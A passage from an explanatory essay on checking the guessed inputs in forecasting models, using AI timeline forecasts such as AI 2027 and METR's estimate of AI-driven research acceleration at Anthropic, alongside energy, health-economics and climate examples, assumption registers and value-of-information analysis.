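The second change rests on much weaker evidence than the first, which is a revised fit to data that other people can repeat. The second change cuts the required horizon threefold, which removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at four months per doubling. No measurement shows how long a horizon full automation requires, and a system's impressive performance doesn't necessarily show it either.

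Months earlier, the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model had moved the group's dates in the opposite direction. Revisions in both directions are mildly reassuring, since they suggest that the forecasters weren't just moving towards a date they favoured. By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues reported only slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them.

### METR's estimate and the 4% surprise

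In November 2026, new evidence became available on how much AI speeds up research, an estimate the group had cut in its December model. METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much faster its models were improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about 15 interviews, examined internal data on computing, staff and AI use, and tracked Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

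| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
| --- | --- |
| Main estimate, Anthropic's models | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| Other choices in the analysis | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Models from all developers | 1.4x |

METR concluded that the pace had roughly doubled, but said it would not be surprised by anything from about 1.3x to 3x. It suggested that the figure for all developers may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate Anthropic's speed-up, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

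The team then guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, turned this into a 1.7x speed-up caused by AI. One way to get there is to raise the total to the power of 0.8, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74. The result depends heavily on both numbers:

| Total speed-up | Share due to AI | Speed-up due to AI |
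| --- | --- | --- |
| 2x | 80% | 1.7x |
| 2x | 50% | 1.4x |
| 1.4x | 80% | 1.3x |
| 3x | 80% | 2.4x |

The total comes from a fit to benchmark data, but the 80% is a guessed parameter, and METR itself calls it substantially uncertain.

Less than three months earlier, under 4% of the simulations with Kokotajlo's values, the fastest in the group, had AI speeding up progress by 1.7x or more in November 2026. The share was even smaller in the other forecasters' versions. One miss at 4% does not prove overconfidence, but this was one of the first outcomes that could test the model's central mechanism.

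Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause in both the parameter values and the equations. They call their analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. The December cut is an obvious possible cause. The old equations did need correcting, but the new estimate seems to have overcorrected. The three-parameter model from August may be less affected, since it starts from a direct estimate of how much AI speeds up coding.

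### New forecasts from the old model

The November update forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher", which a company would rather keep than its human researchers, will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The update also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

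They reached these dates partly by keeping the old simulations and their parameter ranges, then discarding every run that didn't match METR's estimate. The median of the remaining runs was February 2027. When they also required the speed-up to have been 1.2x in May 2026, the date moved later because this implied slower growth.

Filtering is a reasonable way to use new evidence if the model's equations are right, but fewer than 4% of Kokotajlo's runs pass the filter, so the forecast comes from combinations of guesses that he had considered unlikely. If the equations are wrong, some of those runs may match what happened in November for the wrong reasons and predict 2027 poorly. The authors also use simpler extrapolations, which give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. These are more reassuring, although several use data from the same company.

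Some readers thought the group had reacted too strongly. Tadepalli (2026) at first largely agreed with METR, but in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* he argues that the report concerns only AI research. It gives no evidence, he says, about whether a superhuman AI researcher would quickly become better than experts in every other field, where data may be hard to collect. He also thinks that more computing power for experiments probably explains much of the acceleration. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause, but experiments use computing power too. If he is right, the 80% is too high, and the speed-up from AI would be nearer the 1.4x row than the 1.7x one.

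According to Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, extrapolating from benchmarks gives task lengths, at an 80% success rate, 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports for its own research and 41 times as long as Google's. The AI 2027 scenario's forecast is more than 110 times too high for both companies. Part of that larger gap may come from the faulty graph, and everyday research tasks are messier than the ones METR uses. But the comparison provides evidence about real work, which the benchmark index behind METR's main estimate doesn't measure directly.

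The other side replies, reasonably, that AI can speed up research without completing long tasks alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises METR's finding that nothing it saw would clearly stop the acceleration from continuing. Cotra, who now works at METR but had no part in the study, judged that Anthropic had already passed its own policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is a doubling of the pace. Her *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) points out that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. METR's range of 1.3x to 3x spans the 2x threshold.

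Outsiders can't settle most of this, because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses this at the start and quotes the company's reason, which was to withhold confidential information that could help other developers. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions, and it lists what it could and couldn't discuss. It also reports that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can redo the arithmetic that turns 2x and 80% into 1.7x, but they can't check the reasons for the 80%.

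## Publishing guesses so that others can check them

Anthropic withheld much of METR's evidence because it could help other developers, but most modellers have far less that they need to keep confidential. They can make their guesses checkable by publishing a register of assumptions, working code with its data, a log of changes, and a statement of which values are based on judgement.

The register is the inventory that an auditor would otherwise have to reconstruct. The modeller can do it better, while the reasons are still fresh. Each number gets a row. For the learning rate in the small energy model, the row might look like this, turned on its side and with invented details:

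| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Parameter | Learning rate, % fall in unit cost per doubling of production |
| Value and 90% range | 15% (10–20%) |
| Kind of value | Guessed |
| Source | Study of a similar device, which fitted 14% to eleven years of prices |
| Adjustment | Rounded up. No evidence for the extra point |
| Owner | A. Novak, modeller |
| Approved by | R. Osei, project lead |
| Date set | 3 March 2026 |
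| Set before seeing results? | No. An earlier version had already run with 18% |
| Effect on the result | $340 at 15%, and $300 to $497 across the range |
| Support | Pedigree strength 0.45 |
| Review | When the makers have published two years of prices |

Readers can ask the owner about the guess. Anyone who scores the guess in ten years will need the date to tell which evidence the owner could have known about. The "kind of value" entry is the easiest to get wrong, because a number with a citation beside it looks fitted to data even when somebody has adjusted it.

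The change log lists the old value, the new value, the date, the reason and the effect on the result. In this example, it would list the cut in the learning rate from 18% to 15%, which raised the forecast from $300 to $340. In 2025 Lifland apologised for posting a new version of the AI 2027 timelines forecast unannounced while titotal was still writing a critique of the old one. The AI Futures Project now plans quarterly updates and publishes how each forecaster's median date has moved.

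A plain statement of which inputs are guesses can be short, and it belongs next to the headline figure: "One of our five inputs is a measurement. The learning rate, the minimum cost and the growth limit are our judgement, and we assumed that material prices won't change. Varying only the growth limit within our range gives costs from $300 to $527."

An outsider can test a published model in an afternoon by running the code, comparing the parameter register with the values in the code, and tracing the most influential numbers and a few random ones to their sources. One reader of the AI Futures Model noticed that the write-up gave Lifland's required time horizon as 125 years, while the website gave 130. The AI Futures Project attributed the difference to rounding. That mismatch was harmless, but titotal found by a similar comparison that the AI 2027 code didn't use the curve in the write-up.

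### What the rules ask of a judged number

In 2012 the competition to run Britain's West Coast Main Line railway collapsed, partly because errors in models had given bidders incorrect information. The Treasury reviewed how departments use models, and the civil service published a rulebook in 2015. The latest edition is the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025). Its assumptions log covers most of the fields above: a description of each assumption, its effect and reliability, who made it, when and why, and who signed it off.

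In civil service guidance, keeping an assumptions log is a "should", which means that analysts can leave it out if they explain why. A "shall" has no exceptions, as with the rule that the person who checks an analysis must not be the analyst. Departments should also publish a yearly list of their business-critical models, but they can choose whether to publish the assumptions, so outsiders may never see even a complete log.

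*Consolidated Health Economic Evaluation Reporting Standards 2022 (CHEERS 2022) statement* (Husereau, Drummond and colleagues, 2022) sets out a 28-item reporting checklist for health economists. Under item 22, they should report every input, with values, ranges and references. Under item 24, they should report how uncertainty about judgements and inputs affects the findings. The checklist doesn't cover who chose a number or when. The energy modeller would seem to satisfy item 22 by reporting 15%, a range of 10–20% and a citation of the study, without telling readers about the extra point.

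Bojke and colleagues want experts' judgements about numbers to be explicit and their use in the decision to be transparent. Kopec and colleagues give a more specific list.

| Rules | What to record about a judged input | Public? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AQuA Book | effect, reliability, date, reason, who made it, who approved it | optional |
| CHEERS 2022 | value, range, reference, effect of uncertainty | yes, in the article or an appendix |
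| Kopec and colleagues | number of experts, their field, the questions, how the answers became a number | yes |

A full register needs the first row's detail and the second row's publicity.

Energy modellers have put more effort into opening the models themselves. The US Energy Information Administration has released the code of its National Energy Modeling System (NEMS), which it uses to produce its yearly outlook. But DeCarolis, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) admit in *A New Generation of Energy-Economy Modeling at the U.S. Energy Information Administration* that the code is difficult to understand and use after 30 years of additions in several programming languages. Since 2022 the agency has been working on a successor, Project BlueSky, and transparency is one of the project's four aims. The agency also wants simplified modules that it can run many times to measure uncertainty, because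 NEMS users can test their assumptions only by running separate scenarios.

DeCarolis and colleagues point out that many energy models use limits on growth and market share that have no strong empirical basis. Readable code would make those limits easier to find, but someone would still have to write down where each one came from.

### How far modellers comply

The National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, checked the British rules in *Financial modelling in government* (2022), before their latest edition came out. Departments had 962 business-critical models on their registers, and the auditors found no public information for 45 of the 75 they sampled. Only 9 of 17 departments had published their lists since 2013, and only four had updated them since January 2017. The auditors also found that departments had backlogs in updating assumptions and gaps in the evidence for them.

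The lists have improved somewhat. The Cabinet Office (2024) published one in line with a 2023 addendum that recommends annual publication, and the Ministry of Defence says it regularly updates its own. But readers can't check a model's guesses from a list of model names.

*Considering research waste in economic evaluations of low-dose computed tomography screening* reviewed economic studies of lung cancer screening. Of the 45 published since the first version of the CHEERS checklist came out, only six declared that they had used it. Husereau and colleagues found that only 42% of a sample of 50 articles citing the checklist had used it appropriately.

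People often misuse the checklist by turning it into a score, which Husereau and colleagues strongly discourage. *In-hospital costs of malignant brain tumor surgery* scored nine studies this way, and they averaged 62%. With one point per item, a study gains as much from a clear title as from a complete table of inputs. The score also doesn't show whether the inputs are any good.

Reporting on elicited numbers is patchy too. *Structured expert elicitation for long-term survival outcomes in health technology assessment*, a review, found six published studies outside NICE's appraisals. Three used the experts' distributions. The other three apparently used the experts only to rule out implausible models. They didn't report how they had combined the experts' views, so readers can't tell whether they made the mistake of averaging percentiles.

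Few modellers publish code and data. *A meta-epidemiological assessment of transparency indicators of infectious disease models* analysed 1,338 recent papers. Fewer than a quarter shared code or data, and 14% shared both. The figures for 2019 and 2021 were much the same, so the pandemic doesn't seem to have changed sharing habits. *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*, a review of simulated drug trials, found that 23.7% of articles used open-source models and 18.4% shared neither code nor equations.

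Missing parameter values can make a model useless to everyone else. *Model Integration in Computational Biology* describes an attempt to rebuild 455 published models of biological processes, mostly from scratch. For 49% of them, the paper didn't give enough information. Guesswork or help from the original researchers made it possible to rebuild 12% of the 455, but the remaining 37% couldn't be rebuilt, in some cases because the paper left out parameter values. Fewer than 30% of the researchers contacted replied.

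Published code often fails as well. *Reproducible analytical pipelines for healthcare discrete‑event simulation* cites a political science journal that tested the code for 24 of its papers. The code for four ran easily without error, and 58% of the papers gave results that differed from the published ones. Tests at *Management Science* went better after the journal began to require data and code in 2019, which suggests that requiring them works better than recommending them. But even code that runs perfectly only reproduces the authors' guesses, so it cannot replace a register.

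### Pages where readers change the inputs

Some AI forecasters let readers try their own parameter values. In 2025 Epoch AI released GATE, a model in which investment in AI automates more and more work, which raises output and pays for more investment. Readers can change its parameters in an online "playground". Epoch AI tells readers that the results depend on the assumptions and aren't its own forecasts. It calls the quantitative predictions "substantially more uncertain and unreliable" than the general patterns. The software can fail to find the right solution for some settings, so Epoch AI advises readers to change a parameter slightly when a result looks odd. A large jump in the result suggests a calculation error.

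Readers can adjust only the parts of a model that its page exposes. Ryan Greenblatt, whose private estimate of AI's speed-up Kokotajlo used, reviewed GATE for Epoch AI. Even the model's 95th-percentile scenario was much milder than his own median. He thought he disagreed with the equations and that changing the parameters couldn't make up for this, but he wasn't sure, partly because one of his simulations never finished. He asked for presets closer to the views of people like him.

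The AI Futures Model comes with separate parameter sets for its authors, which show disagreements that a single averaged forecast would hide. When a reader praised the group for moving its date from 2027 to 2031, Kokotajlo replied that his own shift was more like 2027 to 2029, because he and Lifland prefer different parameter values.

Another reader complained that the number of parameters in the model was overwhelming, and that the only option was to trust whoever had estimated them and chosen the equations. The complaint is fair. Spending ten minutes on each of the 33 parameters would take five and a half hours, and Greenblatt, a specialist, spent about three hours on all of GATE and skimmed some sections.

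The developers pointed to their sensitivity analysis, the front-page sliders for the five most influential parameters, and the switches that turn parts of the model off. This helps, but which parameters rank as most influential depends on the ranges the developers chose. With Cotra's own range for algorithms, that parameter would not have made such a list. A reader with an hour should probably check the ranges of the top ten parameters rather than the central values of all 33.

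Smaller models are easier to check, but they can bury several guesses in one number, as Kwa's eight-parameter version does.

### Published reviews and payments for errors

Epoch AI also published what its reviewers wrote. The economist Ben Golub recommended GATE for publication and praised its treatment of bottlenecks. His main criticism was that the model fixes how well human work and AI work complement each other, though this will probably change as AI improves. He thought many of its predictions might be sensitive to this assumption. He also found some equations unexplained.

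Golub mentions in passing an assumption that software efficiency doubles about every 16 months. Epoch's own estimate for training algorithms, 3.0x a year, implies a doubling in less than eight months. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but an auditor would want to check, and the discrepancy is easy to spot because the review is published.

A published review also shows how much checking took place. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, hundreds of people reviewed the AI 2027 text, and the page names many of them. That review didn't prevent the mismatch that titotal found. Some reviewers had seen only parts of the project, and readers can't tell from a list of names whether anyone opened the code. Greenblatt's disclosure that the review took "around 3 hours", with some sections skimmed, is more useful for judging how thorough the checking was.

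The same page offers $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing the group's mind on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. titotal and Johnson were paid under this kind of promise, and the corrections moved Lifland's median date by more than two years. The money probably didn't cause this, since titotal spent far more of his spare time on the work than $500 would cover. He could do it only because the code was public. Payments also suit clear mistakes better than doubtful judgements. Nobody can prove that a 10% shrink rate is an error, so a critic has to persuade the people who chose it.

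### Setting values before seeing results

A modeller who sees the model's answer before settling the guesses can steer towards the answer they expect without being dishonest. Suppose the small AI model gives 21.6 years and the modeller thinks this is too long. They reread the evidence on the factors of ten still needed, decide that 10 is more reasonable than 12, and get 18 years. They would probably not have reread the evidence if the first answer had been 18.

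To keep the results from influencing the guesses, the modeller can write down every value with its reason, post the list publicly with a date, and only then run the model. If a value later turns out to be a mistake, they can correct it and publish the results from both the original and corrected values.

Very few modeling studies publish their plans in advance. Almost none of the 1,338 infectious disease papers were registered, and none of the nine brain surgery studies reported an analysis plan, which has been on the CHEERS checklist since 2022. One exception is Svensson, Siverskog and colleagues (2025). They published their methods for *Reproducibility of published model-based cancer drug cost-effectiveness analyses* before testing whether studies from 2015 to 2023 contain enough information to be reproduced.

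There is little evidence that blind values change a forecast. The closest case in AI is Lifland's blind estimate of how much easier some jumps in task length are than others. It exposed a problem with the AI 2027 formula, but he kept the formula.

### Several teams, one model

Independent teams can reach very different results from the same evidence. Frederix, in *The Cloudy Crystal Ball of Cost-Effectiveness Studies*, compared 11 published analyses of the breast cancer drugs anastrozole and tamoxifen. All used data from the same trial, yet their results differed more than 20-fold, a spread that a reader of only one analysis would not have seen. Differences between countries didn't explain the spread, and Frederix attributes it to different ways of handling the data.

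When each team also builds its own model, it is hard to tell whether the values or the equations cause the disagreement. If the teams fill in one model, they can swap values one at a time. Suppose two teams use the small AI model:

| Factors of ten needed | Years per factor | Wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 (team A) | 1.8 (team A) | 21.6 years |
| 8 (team B) | 1.8 (team A) | 14.4 years |
| 12 (team A) | 1.0 (team B) | 12.0 years |
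| 8 (team B) | 1.0 (team B) | 8.0 years |

Starting from team A's forecast, the pace accounts for 9.6 years of the difference and the distance for 7.2, so the teams should argue about pace first. These add up to more than the total gap of 13.6 years because the two effects interact.

Swapping inputs can also reveal that two teams reached similar answers from different guesses. In the small drug model, a phase 2 success rate of 0.3 and an 11% cost of capital give a cost of $1,011 million per approval, while 0.2 and 5% give $967 million. Each team should therefore publish its input values as well as its answer.

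The AI Futures Project comes close to this arrangement. In August 2026, its three forecasters' dates for Automated Coder were still more than two years apart. They are colleagues who adjust towards one another's views, so separate teams would probably differ more.

### Evidence that outsiders can't see

Some evidence has to stay private. Under the British rules, a department can leave a model off its public list for reasons such as national security, commercial interests, unfinished policy, or the risk that people might change their behaviour if they knew about it. In health, *Characterizing the Validity and Real-World Utility of Health Technology Assessments in Healthcare* argues that model code rarely contains much valuable intellectual property, since most modellers use the same standard methods. Companies have a better reason to protect patient data from their trials. A modeller can often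 publish the code even if the data must stay closed.

An inspector with inside access can do some of the checking that the public would otherwise do. During one department's 2020–21 audit, the National Audit Office found errors of £800 million and £45 million in two models that nobody had independently verified. The department corrected both before it published its accounts. METR's visit to Anthropic was similar, although Anthropic could decide which evidence METR published. CHEERS encourages a weaker version, in which modellers share an unlocked copy of their model with a journal's editors and reviewers.

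The modeller can also show how much the confidential evidence affects the result. Suppose a company's private records put the cost of phase 3 at $150 million, and public sources support anything from $100 million to $200 million. The drug model gives $1,011 million with the private figure and $884 million to $1,137 million with the public range. Readers who don't trust the company can use the public range instead, and can see that the choice does not change the result much.

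### Guesses that people believed anyway

Readers often remember a published number without its caveats. Cotra's report became a standard reference for AI timelines despite her warning about algorithmic progress. AI 2027 had a footnote explaining that its forecasters' median dates were later than 2027. When the forecasters published a new model in December 2025, a reader wrote that they had lost some trust in the group because of the "four-year delay", and Kokotajlo had to repeat that his median had been 2028 and Lifland's in the early 2030s.

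GATE's default settings produce 23% growth in the world economy in 2027. *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, from the podcast Empiricrafting, treated this as one of the model's bold claims, although Epoch's documentation warns against reading results as its forecasts. The hosts' reading was somewhat understandable, because somebody had to choose the defaults and most visitors will see nothing else. Epoch has also drawn conclusions from the model. For example, *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) used it to argue for moderate optimism about AI-driven growth. The *Epoch Impact Report 2025* lists calibration with real-world data as further work.

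Lifland hesitated to add a clearer warning about AI 2027's parameters because he thought it might lead some readers to dismiss a forecast he considered informative. This is a real drawback, but a later warning from a critic probably does more damage. Modellers could avoid this dilemma by putting the guess in the headline, as in "23% growth in 2027 if investment and automation follow our default assumptions." This wording is clumsy, but harder to quote without the condition.

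## Deciding what to research next and how far to rely on the model

An audit usually finds more doubtful guesses than there is money to improve. Sensitivity analysis ranks the guesses by how much they change the model's result. But a guess can change the result a lot without changing what anyone should do, and then better data on it wouldn't help the decision. Value of information measures how much a decision would improve, on average, if someone learned an uncertain quantity before making it.

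### What knowing one number is worth

Suppose a company is deciding whether to build a plant for a new device. The plant earns $150 million if the device's learning rate is high and loses $60 million if it is low. The engineers put the chance of a high rate at 0.4.

| Choice | High rate (chance 0.4) | Low rate (chance 0.6) | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Don't build | $0m | $0m | $0m |
| Build now | $150m | −$60m | $24m |
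| Learn the rate, then choose | $150m | $0m | $60m |

Without more information the company should build, because $24 million is better than nothing. If it could learn the rate first, it would build only in the good case and average $60 million. The information is worth the difference, $36 million, and the company shouldn't pay more than that for it. For any single parameter, the formula is:

value of information = average over the parameter's possible values of (payoff of the best choice at that value) − payoff of the best choice now

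Health economists call this the expected value of partial perfect information. "Partial" means that the other parameters stay uncertain.

The plant's payoff also depends on two other uncertain quantities. Steel prices raise or lower it by $10 million, and wages raise or lower it by $30 million, with each direction equally likely.

| Parameter | Length of its bar in a tornado diagram | Value of learning it alone |
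| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning rate | $210m | $36m |
| Wages | $60m | $3m |
| Steel price | $20m | $0m |

Learning the steel price changes the average payoff to $34 million or $14 million. The company builds in both cases, so the information has no value. Learning the wages changes the average payoff to $54 million or −$6 million, so half the time the company would cancel the project and avoid an average loss of $6 million. But once the company knows the learning rate, learning the wages has no value either, because they can't turn a gain of $150 million into a loss or a loss of $60 million into a gain.

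A parameter can have a long bar and not be worth researching. If the plant earned $150 million in the bad case and $360 million in the good one, the learning rate's bar would still be $210 million long, but better information about the rate would be worthless because the company would build either way.

### Studies that are imperfect or late

Real studies give imperfect answers. Suppose a pilot line would identify the learning rate correctly 80% of the time, whichever rate is the true one. The company would build only after a good result, and its average payoff would be 0.4 × 0.8 × 150 − 0.6 × 0.2 × 60 = $40.8 million. The pilot is worth $16.8 million, less than half the value of certainty. A pilot that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing, because the company would still do slightly better by building even after a bad result.

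Waiting costs money too. At a 10% cost of capital, a two-year delay cuts the $60 million to about $50 million and the value of perfect information from $36 million to about $26 million.

The calculation also depends on the guess that it is meant to examine:

| Chance of a high learning rate | Best choice now | Value of learning the rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | build | $6m |
| 0.4 | build | $36m |
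| 0.3 | build | $42m |
| 0.2 | don't build | $30m |

If an overconfident engineer puts the chance of success at 0.9, research looks almost pointless. Research is most valuable when that chance is near 0.29, where building breaks even. An auditor should therefore calculate the value of information using the widest range that anyone defends, as with the Sobol indices.

*A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) shows how to calculate these values from ordinary Monte Carlo runs. Its example estimates that halving traffic's emissions of fine particles would avert an average of 375 strokes a year, with a 95% range of about 120 to 800. If a policy is worth adopting only when it averts more than 500, the current choice is to do nothing, because the average is lower. A run that gives 400 strokes adds nothing to the value of information,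 because doing nothing is still the right choice. A run that gives 700 adds 200, the number of strokes above the threshold. The average of these amounts over all the runs is the value of perfect information.

For a single parameter, the software uses the model runs to fit a curve for each option, relating its payoff to that parameter, then picks the best option at each value of the parameter. An auditor who has already done a global sensitivity analysis can often reuse those runs.

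When a model only supplies an estimate and nobody has a specific decision to make, Jackson and colleagues measure the benefit of learning a parameter's value as the expected fall in the estimate's variance. This equals the parameter's first-order Sobol index multiplied by the total variance, so the two methods rank parameters identically in this case.

### How research funders have used it

Health agencies have the most experience with value of information analysis. *A Pilot Study of Value of Information Analysis to Support Research Recommendations* (Claxton, Eggington and colleagues, 2005) tested it for NICE. A full model takes a long time to build, though, and funders have deadlines. *Rapid assessment of the need for evidence* (Glynn, Gc and colleagues) describes a shortcut that needs nine pieces of information, most of them already in a funding application.

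They used it in a bid to Britain's public funder of health research for a trial of earlier, patient-directed exercise after shoulder surgery. A pilot study had found that the new approach lowered a 100-point pain and disability score by 5.5 points, with a 95% range from 19.8 points better to 8.7 points worse. That leaves a 22% chance that it makes patients worse. The steps were:

1. Average the harm over that 22%, counting zero for the other 78%, and multiply by 9,000 patients a year. This gives 8,584 points a year.
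2. Assume that the answer stays useful for 20 years, and discount later years at 3.5%. This gives 123,467 points.
3. Remove the 4.5 years before the trial reports. This leaves 87,727 points.
4. Divide the trial's cost, about £1.8 million, by that number. This gives £21 per point avoided.

The funder paid for the trial, but the calculation was only part of the application. The £21 per point is a best case because it assumes that the trial would remove all doubt. The researchers guessed the 20 years without data. With ten years, only about five and a half would remain after the trial reported, and the cost would rise to roughly £50 per point. The gain averages just under one point per patient per year of surgery, which a funder might find less impressive than the figure of 87,727.

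Carlson, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Integrating value of research into NCI Clinical Trials Cooperative Group research review*, tested whether estimates of the value of research change decisions. They valued nine proposed trials for SWOG, a large American cancer trials network, at between −$2.1 billion and $16.46 billion. Members of the committee that screens proposals scored each one before and after seeing its estimated value. The scores changed for eight of the nine, six of them in the direction of the estimate, but no proposal moved between approval and rejection. The proposal with the highest value, a trial for cancers of unknown origin, had the worst score beforehand and kept it.

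Information can't harm a decision-maker who is free to ignore it, but some of the values are negative. This happens only when the calculation includes costs. Many of the trials tested very expensive drugs, and doctors would probably prescribe them after a successful trial even where the calculated value of the benefit is below the price. After the study, 42% of the committee members who replied supported using the estimates, 41% were neutral and 17% were opposed.

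*Improving Decision Making for Public R&D Investment in Energy* (2016) combines expert estimates with a model to compare ways of dividing a government's energy research budget. Storage and solar gave the greatest returns, and the actual division of funds was very different from the best one. Such a result may depend on which experts and which model the analyst picked. *Low carbon energy RD portfolios that are robust* (2022) deals with this by keeping competing beliefs separate instead of averaging them. It ranks one portfolio above another only if the first does better under all of those beliefs. This produces a partial ranking, which gives a ministry several defensible options instead of a single winner.

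### Whether breaking a forecast into parts improves it

A model splits one hard question into smaller ones and combines the answers with a formula. This helps only if people know the parts better than the whole. Suppose a forecaster multiplies three quantities and typically misses each by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, the product typically misses by a factor of 2^√3, or about 3.3. If all three errors go the same way, it misses by a factor of eight. Splitting the question is worthwhile only if a direct guess would miss by more than the product does.

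Experiments suggest that splitting a forecast into parts can improve it, but they tested easier problems. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reviews work on splitting a series of past values into its trend and its seasonal pattern. In a 1990 study by Edmundson, people who split the series this way made significantly better forecasts than people who judged it as a whole, and did about as well as statistical methods. However, they could see both parts in the data, whereas nobody can yet observe the computation that a future AI system will need.

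*Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (2024) studied a task closer to guessing about the unknown. Participants gave a direct probability, worked through the question in parts, and could then revise their first answer. Most (69%) kept their first answer. Those who revised improved their Brier scores by 0.05 on average, about the gain from raising a forecast from 60% to 67% for an event that then happens. The exercise seems to have helped them, but people who choose to revise may differ from those who don't.

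Splitting a question can also guard against bias. In the procedure for AI forecasters described in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), one agent writes up to five sub-questions and other agents answer them without being told the main question, so they can't steer their answers towards a particular result. A modeller could do the same with colleagues, asking one for a learning rate and another for a growth limit without mentioning the plant.

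The Biological Anchors report is the best case evidence from AI. Its forecast was about twenty years too late, but because it was built from separate parts, later readers were able to find the faulty part and replace it, which they could not have done with a bare guess of "the 2050s".

### Pindyck's case against the models

In *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (2015), the economist Pindyck criticizes models that estimate the social cost of carbon, which is the monetary value of the damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. He had called them "close to useless" in *Climate Change Policy* (2013).

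Pindyck's first premise is that some inputs are arbitrary and have huge effects. Nordhaus estimated a cost of $11 a tonne, while Stern's policies implied more than $200, mainly because Stern gave more weight to the future. At a discount rate of 1% a year, $100 of damage in 50 years counts as $61 today, but at 5% it counts as only $9. Pindyck argues that because economists disagree about the rate, a modeller can get "almost any result one desires" by choosing it.

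His second premise is that nobody has the data to write the equation for damage. If one damage curve rises with the square of the warming and another with its cube, and both give a 3% loss of output at 3°C, they give losses of 12% and 24% at 6°C. There are no observations of damage at 6°C to show which curve is closer.

The third premise is that Monte Carlo simulation doesn't help. Pindyck took three plausible distributions for the temperature rise, gave them the same mean and variance, and got very different estimates of the value of avoiding the warming. Drawing thousands of values from an arbitrary distribution and putting them into an arbitrary equation adds no knowledge.

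The premises are mostly right, but they don't make the models useless. Economists learned by running the main models that the discount rate matters more than the choice among them. A modeller can also publish the result at each rate, which makes the choice of rate visible. Pindyck's remark that the choice of model hardly matters is less reassuring than it sounds, because the models share similar guesses about damage.

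Pindyck proposes asking experts for the chances of a few catastrophes and feeding them into a simple calculation. In his example, a 10% loss of output has a chance of 0.2, a 30% loss 0.1 and a 50% loss 0.05, for an average loss of 7.5%. If the loss comes in 50 years, it counts as 4.6% today at a discount rate of 1% and 0.7% at 5%. The modeller has as much freedom as before, which Pindyck partly concedes by suggesting a range of rates, but a reader can see that freedom in a minute. The calculation also avoids guessing the steps between emissions and damage. The arithmetic of splitting an estimate into steps supports him here, since nobody knows those steps better than the total.

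### The dispute over AI 2027

Pindyck's complaint that complicated models look more scientific than they are is also titotal's main objection to AI 2027. He accepts rough models as an exercise, but objects that a casual reader who sees the graphs and data will assume the forecast is rigorous, and that people have based life decisions on it.

He also argues that modelers have to justify the complications they add. The forecasters' preferred model started from a future date, when AI would match the best human on a set of research tasks. They therefore had to guess the time horizon, the doubling time and the speed of research at that date, although they had measured the present horizon. Splitting a forecast into stages this way replaces a measured quantity with guessed ones, which should make the forecast worse, by the arithmetic above. Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that the stage perhaps didn't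 belong in the model.

Lifland, replying for himself and his co-author, disagreed with titotal about whether to publish such models. He argued that any forecast of this kind needs judgement, and that publishing the "least bad" model lets readers see where the estimates come from, criticise them and build something better. In support of this, titotal could find the errors only because the code was public. Lifland also reported that the modelling had moved Kokotajlo's date later, to 2028, which counts against the suspicion that it served only to justify a fixed opinion. But Lifland admitted that he had probably tuned some parameters towards his existing beliefs.

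Lifland's reasons justify publishing a model, but promoting its conclusion is a separate act. His reasons don't answer titotal's point that millions of people saw the story and few read the appendix. A wrong number that carries authority can do more harm than no number. A commenter on the critique, JWS, cited *Growth in a Time of Debt*, a well-known economics paper that politicians used to defend spending cuts before other researchers found a spreadsheet error in it.

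Another commenter, Ben West, asked what people should use instead. titotal recommends plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. Gregory Lewis suggested giving AI 2027 a small weight among many models, including some in which progress stalls. Lifland largely accepted the advice about robust plans, but added that nobody can choose among them without at least a vague idea of how likely each future is. That seems right. In the plant example, the company needs to know only whether the chance of a high learning rate is above 0.29. A weak model may be good enough for that, but it would be a poor basis for borrowing against an expected profit of exactly $24 million.

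### Uncertainty in both directions

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander warns against a different mistake, which he calls the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy. People who make it notice that a forecast could be wrong and conclude that they can go on expecting nothing unusual.

The small AI model shows why this doesn't follow. With a standard deviation of 2 for the factors of ten still needed, the chance of a wait under ten years is about 2.5%, and the chance of one over 35 years is about 3%. Doubling the standard deviation while keeping the average the same raises these to about 9% and 8%. More uncertainty about the factors of ten still needed therefore makes both early and late arrival more likely, so the argument doesn't support treating the early date as the safe assumption either. Alexander updates only slightly on such forecasts, which is reasonable given the thin evidence for them.

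### Explaining instead of projecting

Elder and colleagues want modellers to use models to explain how a policy works rather than to predict the size of its effect. For example, modellers would defend the claim that reducing investors' risk lowers interest rates and so makes wind farms cheaper to build, rather than the claim that a policy "would increase onshore wind capacity by 20-50%". People can test that kind of explanation without trusting the model.

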